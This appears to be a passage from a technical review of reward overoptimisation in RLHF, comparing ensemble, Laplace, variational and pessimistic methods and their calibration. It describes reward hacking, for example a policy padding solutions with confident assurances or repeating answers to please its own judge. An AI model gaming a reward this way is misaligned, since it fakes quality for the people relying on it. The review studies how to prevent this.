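On TL;DR, the reward models learned real but weak tendencies in the data and extrapolated them too far. For example, a slightly longer summary is often better, but one twice as long is not necessarily better still. All five ensemble members learned the same tendency and extrapolated it in the same direction, so disagreement among them did not reveal the error.

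The use of lists is harder to explain, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The reward models may have associated lists with something else that people liked, such as thoroughness. Only three of the five members produced policies that used lists in about half their answers, so a more pessimistic rule might have limited the use of lists better than the mean did.

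For XSum/NLI, ensembles of either kind helped little. Eisenstein and colleagues think this is because every reward model leads to the same simple strategy of writing short summaries without numbers. Such summaries contain few claims, so they are unlikely to contradict the article. The reward models may be scoring consistency correctly. If so, the problem is that consistency is only part of what makes a summary good, which no estimate of uncertainty about consistency could fix.

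The paper's general explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. As a policy increases its reward, it moves away from that boundary into a region where all the ensemble members may extrapolate alike. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that dropout could fail in the same way. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal version of the result, in which an ensemble removes independent errors but keeps any bias its members share.

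### Cheaper ensembles

Pretraining five networks is far too expensive for most groups, so research after 2023 mostly went the other way and made ensembles cheaper. The cheaper designs also share more of the network:

| Design | What the members share | What differs between them |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | Architecture and source of data | All weights |
| Separate fine-tuning | The pretrained starting point | All weights, to some extent |
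| Adapters | The large network | Adapters and final layers |
| Heads | Everything but the final layer | Final layers |
| Averaged weights | A single final model | Nothing once training is over |

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes the adapter and head designs. If the main network has $M$ parameters and a final layer has $L$, an ensemble of $k$ heads needs $M+kL$ parameters, compared with $k(M+L)$ for $k$ separate models. For a network whose last hidden layer has 2,048 units, ten heads have 20,480 weights in total. The adapter version first fine-tunes the shared network on part of the preference data, then gives each member its own adapter and final layer.

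Since adapters on the same network may turn out much alike, *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) pushes them apart and penalises uncertain rewards. Training the adapters to differ doesn't guarantee that they will disagree most on overrated responses, though. (A Laplace approximation can also be combined with an ensemble, by fitting one around each member.)

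WARM (2024), short for weight-averaged reward models, trains several reward models and averages their weights into one model. Scoring then takes no more compute than with a single reward model. But the averaged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise, and any benefit has to come from a better reward estimate.

Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the adapter approach and WARM both use ensemble members that differ only in fine-tuning. Both methods therefore leave out separate pretraining, the source of diversity that helped most in the pretraining comparison.

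#### Three heads against three models

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, compared ensembles of heads with ensembles of full reward models in policy training. They trained policies with PPO against a single reward model, the minimum of three separate reward models, or the minimum of three heads on one shared network. They fine-tuned the shared network together with the heads, which is unusual for head ensembles. The proxy and the policy were OPT language models with 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model was the 6.7-billion-parameter version.

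The policy trained on a single reward model overoptimised. The three heads largely prevented this and reached about the same gold reward as the three full models, averaged over three seeds. They also needed one epoch of reward-model training, while the full models were trained for three.

This result is encouraging for heads, but they were compared with a weak full ensemble. Ahmed and colleagues chose three members because they understood earlier work to have found no gain from more, but Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable improvement from three to four. The full ensemble's members also shared their pretraining. The experiment therefore suggests that heads can match an ordinary fine-tune ensemble of the same small size, but it did not test them against a more diverse ensemble.

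Ahmed and colleagues also examined calibration, which few of these policy studies did. They describe the minimum over heads as technically miscalibrated but better than predicted at high levels of certainty. Presumably, when the minimum gave one response a high probability of being preferred, that response was preferred even more often than predicted.

Taking the minimum of an ensemble's scores can distort preference probabilities. Suppose two heads score response A at 3 and 0, and both score response B at 1. The mean scores are 1.5 and 1, which gives A a 62% chance of being preferred. The minimum scores are 0 and 1, which gives A only 27%. If A wins 62% of such comparisons, the minimum is badly miscalibrated. It may still be the better score to optimise, because optimising a policy for high reward disproportionately favours responses for which the score of 3 is wrong.

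Ahmed and colleagues believe that this pessimism helps prevent overoptimisation, but their main policy runs used only the minimum, so they didn't test whether it produced better policies than the better-calibrated mean of the same heads. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the two rules with full models and found the minimum worse overall.

### Fewer bad runs, but no higher average

By 2025, some researchers were asking whether using uncertainty could make training more dependable even if it didn't raise the average reward. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) got ten reward estimates for each response from ten heads on one Gemma network with 2 billion parameters. They first trained the network with a single head, then froze it, added nine more heads and trained only the heads. The first stage took 51 hours and the second took seven.

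The heads disagreed considerably despite sharing all their features. On the preferred responses in RewardBench, the average variance of their scores was above 4. The difference in reward between the preferred and rejected responses also varied between heads, so constant offsets in their scores can't explain the disagreement.

Banerjee and colleagues did not subtract the variance from the reward. They used it to set the strength of the KL penalty separately for each response:

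$$\hat R(x,y)-\sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\hat R$ is the mean of the heads and $\sigma^2$ their variance. Making a response more likely costs more if the heads disagree about it.

They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this objective and 80 with ordinary PPO, and scored them with a reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| Across 80 policies | Ordinary PPO | Variance-weighted PPO |
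|---|---|---|
| Mean true reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance of true reward | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Share of policies worse than the starting policy | 29% | 5% |

The difference in means is not statistically significant, but the other two differences are. If the rewards are roughly normally distributed, these figures imply that the starting policy scored about 0.16. Both methods improved on it by a similar amount on average, so the new objective's consistency didn't come simply from leaving the policy unchanged.

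However, it may have done so with a stronger penalty overall. In the published objectives, ordinary PPO multiplies the log ratio by 1, while the new version multiplies it by the variance. If the variance during training resembled the values above 4 on RewardBench, the new version's penalty was about four times as strong. Banerjee and colleagues don't report a run of ordinary PPO with a uniform penalty of the same average strength, which would have shown whether varying the penalty between responses mattered.

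Further tests on six combinations of newer policies and prompted judges gave similar results, with lower variance and no significant change in the mean. These tests are weaker evidence about reward exploitation because they gave the policy no persistent error to learn. Each judge gave a range of scores for a response. Training used a random number from that range, while the midpoint counted as the true reward, so the error changed with every draw and averaged zero. The benefit shrank as the uncertainty became more similar across responses, which makes sense because a variance-weighted penalty is then nearly uniform.

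### Ensembles of judges in 2026

Two tests from 2026 used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with known correct answers, so they did not need a gold model.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, tested best-of-n with five judges from three model families. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 candidate solutions to each problem, and the judges' combined score selected one. At least one candidate was correct for 44 of the 120 test problems. The mean of the five judges selected a correct solution for 12 problems, the minimum and the variance-penalised score for 13 each, and the single judge that had performed best on separate data for 9. No rule was significantly better than the mean.

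Combining judges did help a little. The five together selected about three more correct solutions per 120 problems than a judge working alone did on average, with an interval that runs from almost zero to seven. The ensemble reduced inflation in the selected solutions' scores more clearly than it improved the solutions themselves. A separate test suggests why the gains were small: averaging four judges reduced the error about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. (That figure may be too low. The comparison used another language model as its measure of quality, and any error in that model counts as an error shared by all four judges.)

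The model that wrote the solutions was very weak, solving only 3% of the problems per attempt, and the experiment involved no policy training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) used a more capable policy, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it against its judges for much longer than needed. Each judge was a language model that read a solution and answered whether it was correct, and the reward was the log-probability of "Yes". These judges were not trained on preferences, so they are not reward models in the usual sense, but a policy can exploit them in much the same way.

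When the policy was its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and later collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to fill its solutions with assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or to repeat the answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four judges: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but the same collapse followed because the policy had found patterns of reasoning that most of the judges scored highly.

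These judges were more diverse than any ensemble whose members differ only in random seed, and the averaging rule was mildly pessimistic. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average log-probability corresponds to 0.31, well below the ordinary average of 0.75. One such low probability would have reduced the policy's reward substantially, so the judges probably gave few of them to the exploited solutions.

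A small amount of outside information worked much better. Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single judge, the policy itself, and included the correct answer in its prompt for some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended training when the judge had answers to 10% of the problems, and declined slightly but did not collapse when it had answers to only 1%.

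## Experiments on exploited reward errors: Laplace, variational and dropout models

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. Laplace and variational methods estimate uncertainty in other ways, often from a single reward model, so they might detect some errors that ensembles miss. There are fewer experiments on these methods than on ensembles, and only one also reports ordinary calibration scores.

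### A Laplace penalty in best-of-n sampling

Yang and colleagues repeated the gold-reward experiment of Coste and colleagues with a Laplace approximation over the adapter weights. They used the same policy and gold model, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The proxy was a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and adapters of rank 8. (It appears to be the same base model that Coste and colleagues count as 44 million, after removing its output layer.)

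The policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, enough to estimate the gold reward at every smaller $n$ without drawing new samples. Suppose there were only four responses, ranked by proxy score, and $n=2$. Of the six possible pairs, the top response has the higher proxy score in three, the second in two and the third in one. The expected gold reward is therefore 3/6 of the first response's gold score, plus 2/6 of the second's and 1/6 of the third's. At $n=12{,}500$ the estimate uses only one response per prompt, so it is noisiest where overoptimisation is strongest.

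Yang and colleagues tried two penalties, where $r$ is the ordinary reward and $\Lambda$ its Laplace variance:

$$r-k\sqrt{\Lambda}\qquad\text{and}\qquad r-k\Lambda.$$

With $k=0$, both select the same responses as the ordinary reward model, so any improvement must come from the penalty. It is harder to isolate the penalty's effect with ensembles, because averaging several models can improve the reward even without a penalty.

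Without a penalty, the gold reward eventually fell as $n$ grew. Both penalties reduced this overoptimisation considerably. They performed about equally well, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance penalty at small $n$. (The paper shows these results only as graphs.)

The main tests used values of $k$ from 1 to 10. When Yang and colleagues raised $k$ as high as 30, performance fell faster with the standard-deviation penalty than with the variance penalty. This may be weak evidence about which is better, because the same $k$ doesn't give both penalties the same strength. For a response with a standard deviation of 0.3, $k=30$ subtracts 9 points under the standard-deviation penalty and 2.7 under the variance penalty. If $k$ is large enough, both rules pick the response with the smallest variance, regardless of reward.

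Combining Laplace with an ensemble worked better than the ensemble alone, but the ensemble baseline appears to be a plain mean with no penalty for disagreement. The result suggests that adding a Laplace penalty improves on plain averaging, but it doesn't show that Laplace variance predicts reward errors better than ensemble variance does. Yang and colleagues also report no calibration score, so it is unclear whether the variances were accurate or just larger on strange responses.

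The paper's conclusion also says that the method achieved the highest gold reward in RLHF, without a KL penalty, but the paper reports no reinforcement learning result for Laplace. Its appendix is described as giving training details for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and reinforcement learning, but it includes them only for the first two. The reported evidence covers selection among responses sampled from the starting policy, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning can move much further from that starting point.

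### Last-layer uncertainty during policy training

*Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang et al., 2024) comes closest to testing Laplace-style uncertainty in policy training. Its method, AdvPO, uses the last-layer embeddings of the reward model's training data to estimate a range of plausible rewards, then trains the policy against the most pessimistic reward in that range. The uncertainty estimate is close to a last-layer Laplace approximation and needs only one reward model.

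The pessimism applies to the policy's average reward. If the last layer is linear and its weights can lie anywhere in an ellipsoid given by the curvature matrix $H$, the worst-case average is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\epsilon\sqrt{\bar z^\top H^{-1}\bar z},$$

where $\bar z$ is the average embedding of the policy's responses and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the ellipsoid. Suppose that a policy writes two responses equally often, and their embeddings are $z$ and $-z$. Both rewards may be very uncertain, but any change in the weights that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The average embedding is zero, so there is no penalty until the policy starts to favour one of the responses. A separate penalty for each response would apply from the start.

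Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared AdvPO with a reward model ensemble, BSPO and their own advantage-sign method. BSPO keeps the policy close to responses that the starting policy could have written. The researchers trained policies with a variant of GRPO on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and on the AlpacaFarm instructions. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model for the smaller summarisation policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger policies.

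The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to a reference response after training.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| No uncertainty | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
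| Ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Advantage sign | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

AdvPO beat the ensemble in four of the six settings and was slightly behind in the other two. Its largest lead was with the smallest policy, where the ensemble did worse than training that ignored uncertainty. One of the ensemble-trained policy's summaries was little more than the word "help" repeated. Either all three reward models overrated such text, or the penalty for disagreement was too small to matter.

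I wouldn't conclude from this that last-layer uncertainty is generally better than an ensemble. The ensemble had three members, and Coste and colleagues had found that three members did noticeably worse than four. Its members were also smaller than the single reward model the other methods used, although using full-size members didn't help with the smallest policy (5.9%). Ono and colleagues list the settings they tried for AdvPO, BSPO and their own method, but none for the ensemble's penalty. They had to write their own versions of AdvPO and BSPO, and several results for the larger policies come from a single run.

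With the smallest policy, AdvPO took about 45% longer per training step than plain training. The ensemble of small models took about as long as plain training.

### How much of the gain comes from uncertainty

The advantage-sign method uses GRPO's advantage $A_j$, which is a response's reward minus the average reward of its group, here eight responses. A reward error that flips the sign of $A_j$ pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

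Ono and colleagues calculate how far the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to move to flip the sign. If $h_j$ is the response's embedding and $\bar h$ is the group's average embedding, this distance is

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}.$$

A response is fragile if its reward is close to the average or its embedding is unusual for the group. The method replaces its advantage with

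$$\tilde A_j=A_j-\mathrm{sign}(A_j)\,\epsilon\,\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert.$$

With $\epsilon=0.6$, a response with an advantage of 2 at a distance of 4 from the group's average embedding ends up with $2-2.4=-0.4$, so training discourages it. A response with an advantage of 1 at a distance of 1 ends up with $1-0.6=0.4$. The method sets $\epsilon$ separately for each batch so that a chosen fraction of the advantages change sign.

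These formulas don't depend on where the labelled comparisons lie, so two reward models with the same weights would give the same $\Delta_j$ even if one had been trained on a thousand times as many comparisons. The distance therefore measures sensitivity to the weights, which is not quite the same as epistemic uncertainty. Ono and colleagues derive a last-layer Laplace version that uses the labelled data, replacing the ordinary distance with $\sqrt{(h_j-\bar h)^\top H^{-1}(h_j-\bar h)}$. They don't test it, so it is unknown whether taking the location of the labelled comparisons into account would have helped.

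Much of the gain doesn't require embeddings. With the smallest policy, a version that uses only the size of the advantage, and so treats rewards close to the group average as less reliable, reached 54.3%. The full method reached 60.0%, AdvPO 47.0% and plain training 21.0%.

Early stopping would also have recovered most of the gain. Plain training peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while the advantage-sign method peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. However, knowing when to stop requires the gold reward or something like it. Both methods also still needed a small KL penalty, because the gold reward collapsed when the penalty was very weak.

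#### More accurate rewards, worse policies

Ono and colleagues also measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model on pairs of the policy's own responses, averaged over training. They repeated this for several values of the fraction of advantages that change sign.

| Fraction that change sign | Pythia 1B: proxy accuracy | Win rate | Qwen 1.5B: proxy accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
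| Plain training | 52.9% | 21.0% | 65.8% | 66.9% |
| 0.1 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 67.1% | 66.0% |
| 0.2 | 60.3% | 30.1% | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| 0.3 | 62.1% | 49.8% | 69.3% | 63.7% |
| 0.4 | 62.8% | 60.0% | 71.0% | 60.1% |
| 0.5 | 64.6% | 53.4% | 71.7% | 53.6% |

With Qwen, every increase in the fraction made the proxy more accurate on the policy's responses but the final policy worse, probably because a more cautious policy stays among responses that the proxy scores accurately and misses improvements elsewhere. With Pythia, the proxy was barely better than guessing after plain training, so the benefit of caution outweighed the missed improvements up to a fraction of 0.4.

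The best setting was 0.4 for one model and 0.1 for the other. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its gold win rate on the evaluation prompts. Someone training against real human preferences would have no such score to consult, and using Pythia's best setting with Qwen would have cost seven points relative to plain training. The amount of preference data also changes the best setting. With 20 times as many comparisons for Pythia, a fraction of 0.4 raised proxy accuracy from 59.8% to 69.2% but lowered the win rate from 64.1% to 43.0%. (The reward model seems to have overfitted at that size, and these are single runs.)

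Updating the reward model during training worked nearly as well as allowing for its errors. When Ono and colleagues retrained the reward model every 100,000 samples to suit the policy's current responses, plain training reached 57.6% with the smallest policy. Adding the advantage-sign method raised this to 62.3%.

### A variational reward model in reinforcement learning

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, apply variational inference to the preference probability instead of the weights. Their reward model reads $N$ example comparisons, then gives each response a utility $u$ and a confidence score $s$. For a pair of responses, these values determine a beta distribution over the probability that the first is better. Its mean is $\mu=\sigma(u_1-u_2)$, as in Bradley–Terry, and its concentration $\tau$ grows with the two confidence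 scores.

Training balances the fit to the observed preference against a KL term that pulls the distribution towards a uniform one. If $\lambda$ is the strength of that term, Hong and colleagues prove that the loss on a single pair is lowest at

$$\mu^*=\frac{1+N/\lambda}{2+N/\lambda},\qquad \tau^*=2+\frac{N}{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$ and eight examples, the best mean $\mu^*$ is 0.988 and the best concentration $\tau^*$ is 82. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training has no such limit and keeps pushing the probability towards 1. The limit should reduce extreme rewards, but the optimum is the same for every pair. By the same calculation, noisy labels change $\mu^*$ but not $\tau^*$. The loss therefore does not directly lower $\tau$ for responses unlike the training data, and a penalty against exploitation would depend on that drop.

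Hong and colleagues use an unusual definition of calibration. They reverse the labels on a fraction of the examples, then check whether the model follows the reversed preference on the same fraction of new pairs. Their "ECE" is the average difference between the two fractions, and it was 0.076 with 64 examples. It measures how closely the reward model follows its examples, so it can't be compared with the ECE of other reward models.

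For policy training they turn the two outputs into one reward,

$$R=\log(1+e^{s})\times u,$$

which they describe as a heuristic. It pulls the reward towards zero when confidence is low, which works as pessimism only if the utility is positive. This is a problem because the preference probabilities depend only on differences in utility. Suppose that two responses have utilities of 2 and 1 and confidence factors of 1 and 3. Their rewards are 2 and 3, so the second response wins. Subtracting 3 from both utilities changes no preference probability, but the rewards become −1 and −6, and the first response wins.

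Hong and colleagues trained a Qwen3 policy with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on the 500 problems of MATH500:

| Training reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 37.2% |
| Exact check of the answer | 50.4% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model, 8B | 51.4% |
| Variational, λ = 0.5 | 50.2% |
| Variational, λ = 0.1 | 53.8% |

The better variational model solved 12 more problems than the Bradley–Terry model and 17 more than the exact check. With 500 problems, each percentage has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The two reward models also differ in size and base model, and only the variational one was given eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as examples. Since no run used $u$ alone as the reward, the result doesn't show whether the confidence score helped.

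### Better calibration and better selection together

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents BayesianPRM, a process reward model, which scores partial solutions. BayesianPRM is the clearest case in which calibration and selection improved together.

The method separates two causes of error. The reward model's predictions may be wrong for the policy that generated its training data, or they may be correct for that policy but used with a weaker one, which is the problem Park and colleagues had found. If the training policy would succeed 80% of the time and the weaker policy 50%, a reward of 0.8 is correct for the training policy but 0.3 too high for the weaker one. More labels from the training policy wouldn't remove this error.

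BayesianPRM combines an ensemble with variational inference:

1. Train 20 reward heads on a shared 8-billion-parameter network, each with a fixed random prior function.
2. On a held-out fifth of the data, train a small network to predict which heads to trust for a given partial solution. Its loss is an evidence lower bound over the 20 heads.
3. Multiply each head's weight by $e^{-r_m/0.05}$, where $r_m$ is that head's reward, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
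4. Use the weighted average as the reward.

The third step is strongly pessimistic. If three equally trusted heads give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their plain mean is 0.73, but the reweighted average is 0.501, just above the minimum.

Qiao and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks of questions about images. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the process reward model chose one. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks. The Brier score here is the mean squared difference between the predicted and measured success rates. In the lower group, the held-out data had labels from the same model that wrote the test solutions.

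| Process reward model | Held-out labels from the tested model | Brier score | ECE | Best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 0.2090 | 0.257 | 54.96% |
| BetaPRM | No | 0.2251 | 0.286 | 55.65% |
| DreamPRM | No | 0.2301 | 0.286 | 55.58% |
| BayesianPRM | No | 0.1731 | 0.186 | 56.50% |
| Temperature scaling | Yes | 0.2599 | 0.290 | 54.47% |
| Quantile regression | Yes | 0.1668 | 0.187 | 56.01% |
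| BayesianPRM | Yes | 0.1231 | 0.126 | 56.75% |

BayesianPRM had a lower Brier score than the quantile regression of Park and colleagues (0.1231 against 0.1668) and selected better answers on all four benchmarks. Better calibration can therefore accompany better selection. One reason is that BayesianPRM changes the order of the solutions as well as the level of their scores. It also classified human-labelled reasoning steps as right or wrong more accurately than the standard model, with an F1 score of 62.2 against 59.8. The Brier score also improves when a model separates right from wrong more accurately, so part of the improvement should help selection.

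Pessimism also improved calibration here, unlike in the earlier two-head example. Qiao and colleagues' reward models mostly overestimated success, so lowering the estimates brought them closer to the truth. Removing the third step made both calibration and selection worse. Qiao and colleagues note that the correction works best when most errors are overestimates.

The size of the calibration gain is a poor predictor of the size of the selection gain. Labels from the tested model improved BayesianPRM's Brier score by 0.05, but its accuracy rose by only a quarter of a point. BetaPRM, which predicts a beta distribution over the success rate, and DreamPRM, which reweights the kinds of training data, were worse calibrated than the standard model but selected better answers. The differences in accuracy are also small. Choosing the most common of the 16 answers, which requires no reward model, gave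 an accuracy of 54.3%.

A plain average of reward heads gave 55.35%, so BayesianPRM's weights added a little over one percentage point. This comparison is more informative than the one with a single model because it separates the effect of weighting the heads from the effect of having several.

However, best-of-16 is only about 1.8 nats of optimisation, and Qiao and colleagues did not train a policy against their rewards. A policy trained for thousands of steps could learn to produce partial solutions that all 20 heads overrate, and neither step 2 nor step 3 could correct that shared error.

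### Comparisons that are missing

The comparisons in these four papers don't include dropout or Gaussian processes, and none of the papers trains policies against all five families under one setup. Evidence about dropout and Gaussian processes in policy training comes mainly from the control experiments, which provide little evidence about a language model that can write any response.

Both methods could be tested. Testing dropout requires only a reward model trained with dropout, whereas Yang and colleagues set the dropout probability to zero. An exact Gaussian process would be harder to test but feasible. The 46,000 comparisons in Coste and colleagues' design involve up to 92,000 responses, whose kernel matrix would take up about 68 gigabytes. Approximations with inducing points would need much less memory.

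None of the four papers reports both ordinary calibration scores and results from policy training, so they can't show whether a better-calibrated reward model leaves fewer errors for a trained policy to exploit.

A best-of-$n$ comparison of all five families would need fairly little compute. The starting policy generates the responses whatever the reward model, so every method could score the same 12.5 million responses, and the gold model would need to score them only once. Methods couldn't share responses this way in policy training, because each reward model leads the policy to different responses and needs its own training runs.

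## Theory: why better calibration can leave the policy no better

Few policy experiments report calibration, so they can't show why a better-calibrated reward model might fail to produce a better policy. Theory suggests several reasons, but it also offers a strong argument that better calibration should help.

### Calibrated scores and the optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered a choice among three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimate of each option's value is unbiased, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 100 options, the expected disappointment is 2.5.

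The disappointment shrinks slowly when the options really differ. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) traced to an error in their simulation.)

Their remedy is to rank options by posterior mean. Let $D$ be everything known when making the choice, let $m_i=\mathbb{E}[V_i\mid D]$ be the posterior mean of option $i$'s value, and let $i^*$ be the option chosen. Since $D$ determines the choice,

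$$\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}-m_{i^*}]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}\mid D]-m_{i^*}\big]=0.$$

This holds for any number of options, even if their errors are correlated. If a reward model's posterior means were correct, its predicted reward for the selected response would therefore not exceed the true reward on average.

Avoiding disappointment doesn't necessarily improve the choice. Suppose that the three true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the errors also have variance 1. The highest estimate then averages 1.20, but the option it belongs to is worth only 0.60 on average. The posterior mean is half of each estimate, so it correctly averages 0.60 for that option, but the person still picks the same one. A reward model that gave every response the average reward would also avoid disappointment, but it would be useless for choosing between responses.

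Shrinking estimates toward a prior can change which option is chosen if some estimates are more reliable than others. With a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4 has a posterior mean of 0.6, while an estimate of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25 has a posterior mean of 1.2. Denrell and Liu (2012), cited in a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, showed that the top-scoring option can predictably be the wrong one when reliability varies enough. Uncertainty estimates are useful here because they can be used to decide which scores to shrink most.

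*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the guarantee also requires the right prior. If the true values had a variance of 0.25 instead of the assumed 1, the selected option would have a predicted value of 0.47 but a true value of 0.19. Training keeps changing the distribution of the policy's responses, so a prior that was right for the starting policy may become wrong.

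An experiment could not refute the theorem, but it could show that the theorem is of little use for reward models. The experimenter would check that a reward model's scores match the gold rewards at every level on the starting policy's responses, then train a policy against that model. If the scores exceeded the gold rewards on the trained policy's responses, calibration on the starting policy's responses would not have prevented overestimation after training.

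### Averages and extremes

ECE averages calibration error over ordinary predictions, while best-of-$n$ selects the response with the highest score. Suppose that 1% of responses have a true reward of −1 but score higher than all the others. The remaining 99% have normally distributed true rewards with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly.

A random pair includes an overrated response about 2% of the time. If the model is calibrated on the other pairs, its ECE can't exceed 0.02, which would look excellent on any benchmark. Best-of-$n$ gives a different picture:

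| n | Chance of drawing an overrated response | Average true reward of the selected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.01 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.95 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.36 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | −1.00 |

The chance is $1-0.99^n$. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the general version. Let $u$ be a response's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward at that rank. The expected true reward from best-of-$n$ is

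$$V_n=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

At $n=100$, the top 1% of scores carry 63% of the weight in this integral. Gui and colleagues prove that $V_n$ can fall as $n$ grows only if $Q$ falls somewhere, meaning that over some range of scores, higher-scoring responses are worse on average. They also prove that a defect confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of scores has little effect until $n$ is around $1/\delta$. A test with 32 responses per prompt is therefore weak evidence of how best-of-12,500 will perform.

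Such defects were uncommon in the public data, which covered 13 reward models on five tasks with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving programming problems, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average. With one of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked at $n=2$ and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at $n=32$. With three others, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, any selection made the results worse.

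Ordinary ranking accuracy, which is an average measure, did detect most of this trouble. Gui and colleagues used it to predict where limiting $n$ would help, with an AUROC of 0.972. Predictions from the quality of the top-scoring responses had an AUROC of 0.983, and the difference was not significant. They did not test ECE. If ECE on ordinary responses predicted losses at large $n$ as well as errors among the top scores did, there would be little reason to worry that it is an average.

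### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling and any other increasing recalibration of one model's scores do not change which response best-of-$n$ selects. A reward model's ECE could therefore fall from 0.20 to 0.02 without changing any of the selected responses.

The argument doesn't cover methods that use more than the score. BayesianPRM, for example, weights its reward heads differently for each solution, so it can change how the solutions rank. Rescaling can also change the ranking when a method penalizes variance. In the earlier example with five reward models, subtracting half the variance made response B beat response A by 1.20 to 0.80. Dividing every score by 3 divides the means by 3 but the variances by 9, and A then wins by 0.42 to 0.40.

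In policy training with a KL penalty, the scale of the rewards matters because the optimal policy weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. Dividing the rewards by a temperature $T$ changes this weight to $e^{r/(T\beta)}$, which is the same as multiplying $\beta$ by $T$. For example, a temperature of 2 with $\beta=0.1$ gives the same optimal policy as the original rewards with $\beta=0.2$. Tuning $\beta$ can therefore achieve anything that temperature scaling can. This would be wrong if a policy trained on temperature-scaled rewards reliably beat the policies trained on the original rewards at every value of $\beta$.

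A rescaling that stretches some differences more than others can change the policy in ways that tuning $\beta$ can't undo. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, raised the size of each reward to a power while keeping its sign. With a power of 8, rewards of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.004, 1 and 256. The order stays the same, so best-of-$n$ would have selected the same responses at every power. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on the transformed rewards with a KL penalty. At high powers, the gold reward rose and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept rising.

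### Errors that the ensemble shares

Suppose that each member of an ensemble scores a response at $R+C+E_j$, where $R$ is the true reward, $C$ is an error that all members share and $E_j$ is member $j$'s own error. If $C$ has variance 1 and each $E_j$ has variance 0.25, the error of the mean over $k$ members has variance

$$1+\frac{0.25}{k}.$$

The error variance is 1.25 with one member and 1.05 with five, and it stays above 1 even with a thousand. The variance between members averages 0.25 however large $C$ is, because subtracting one member's score from another's cancels the shared error.

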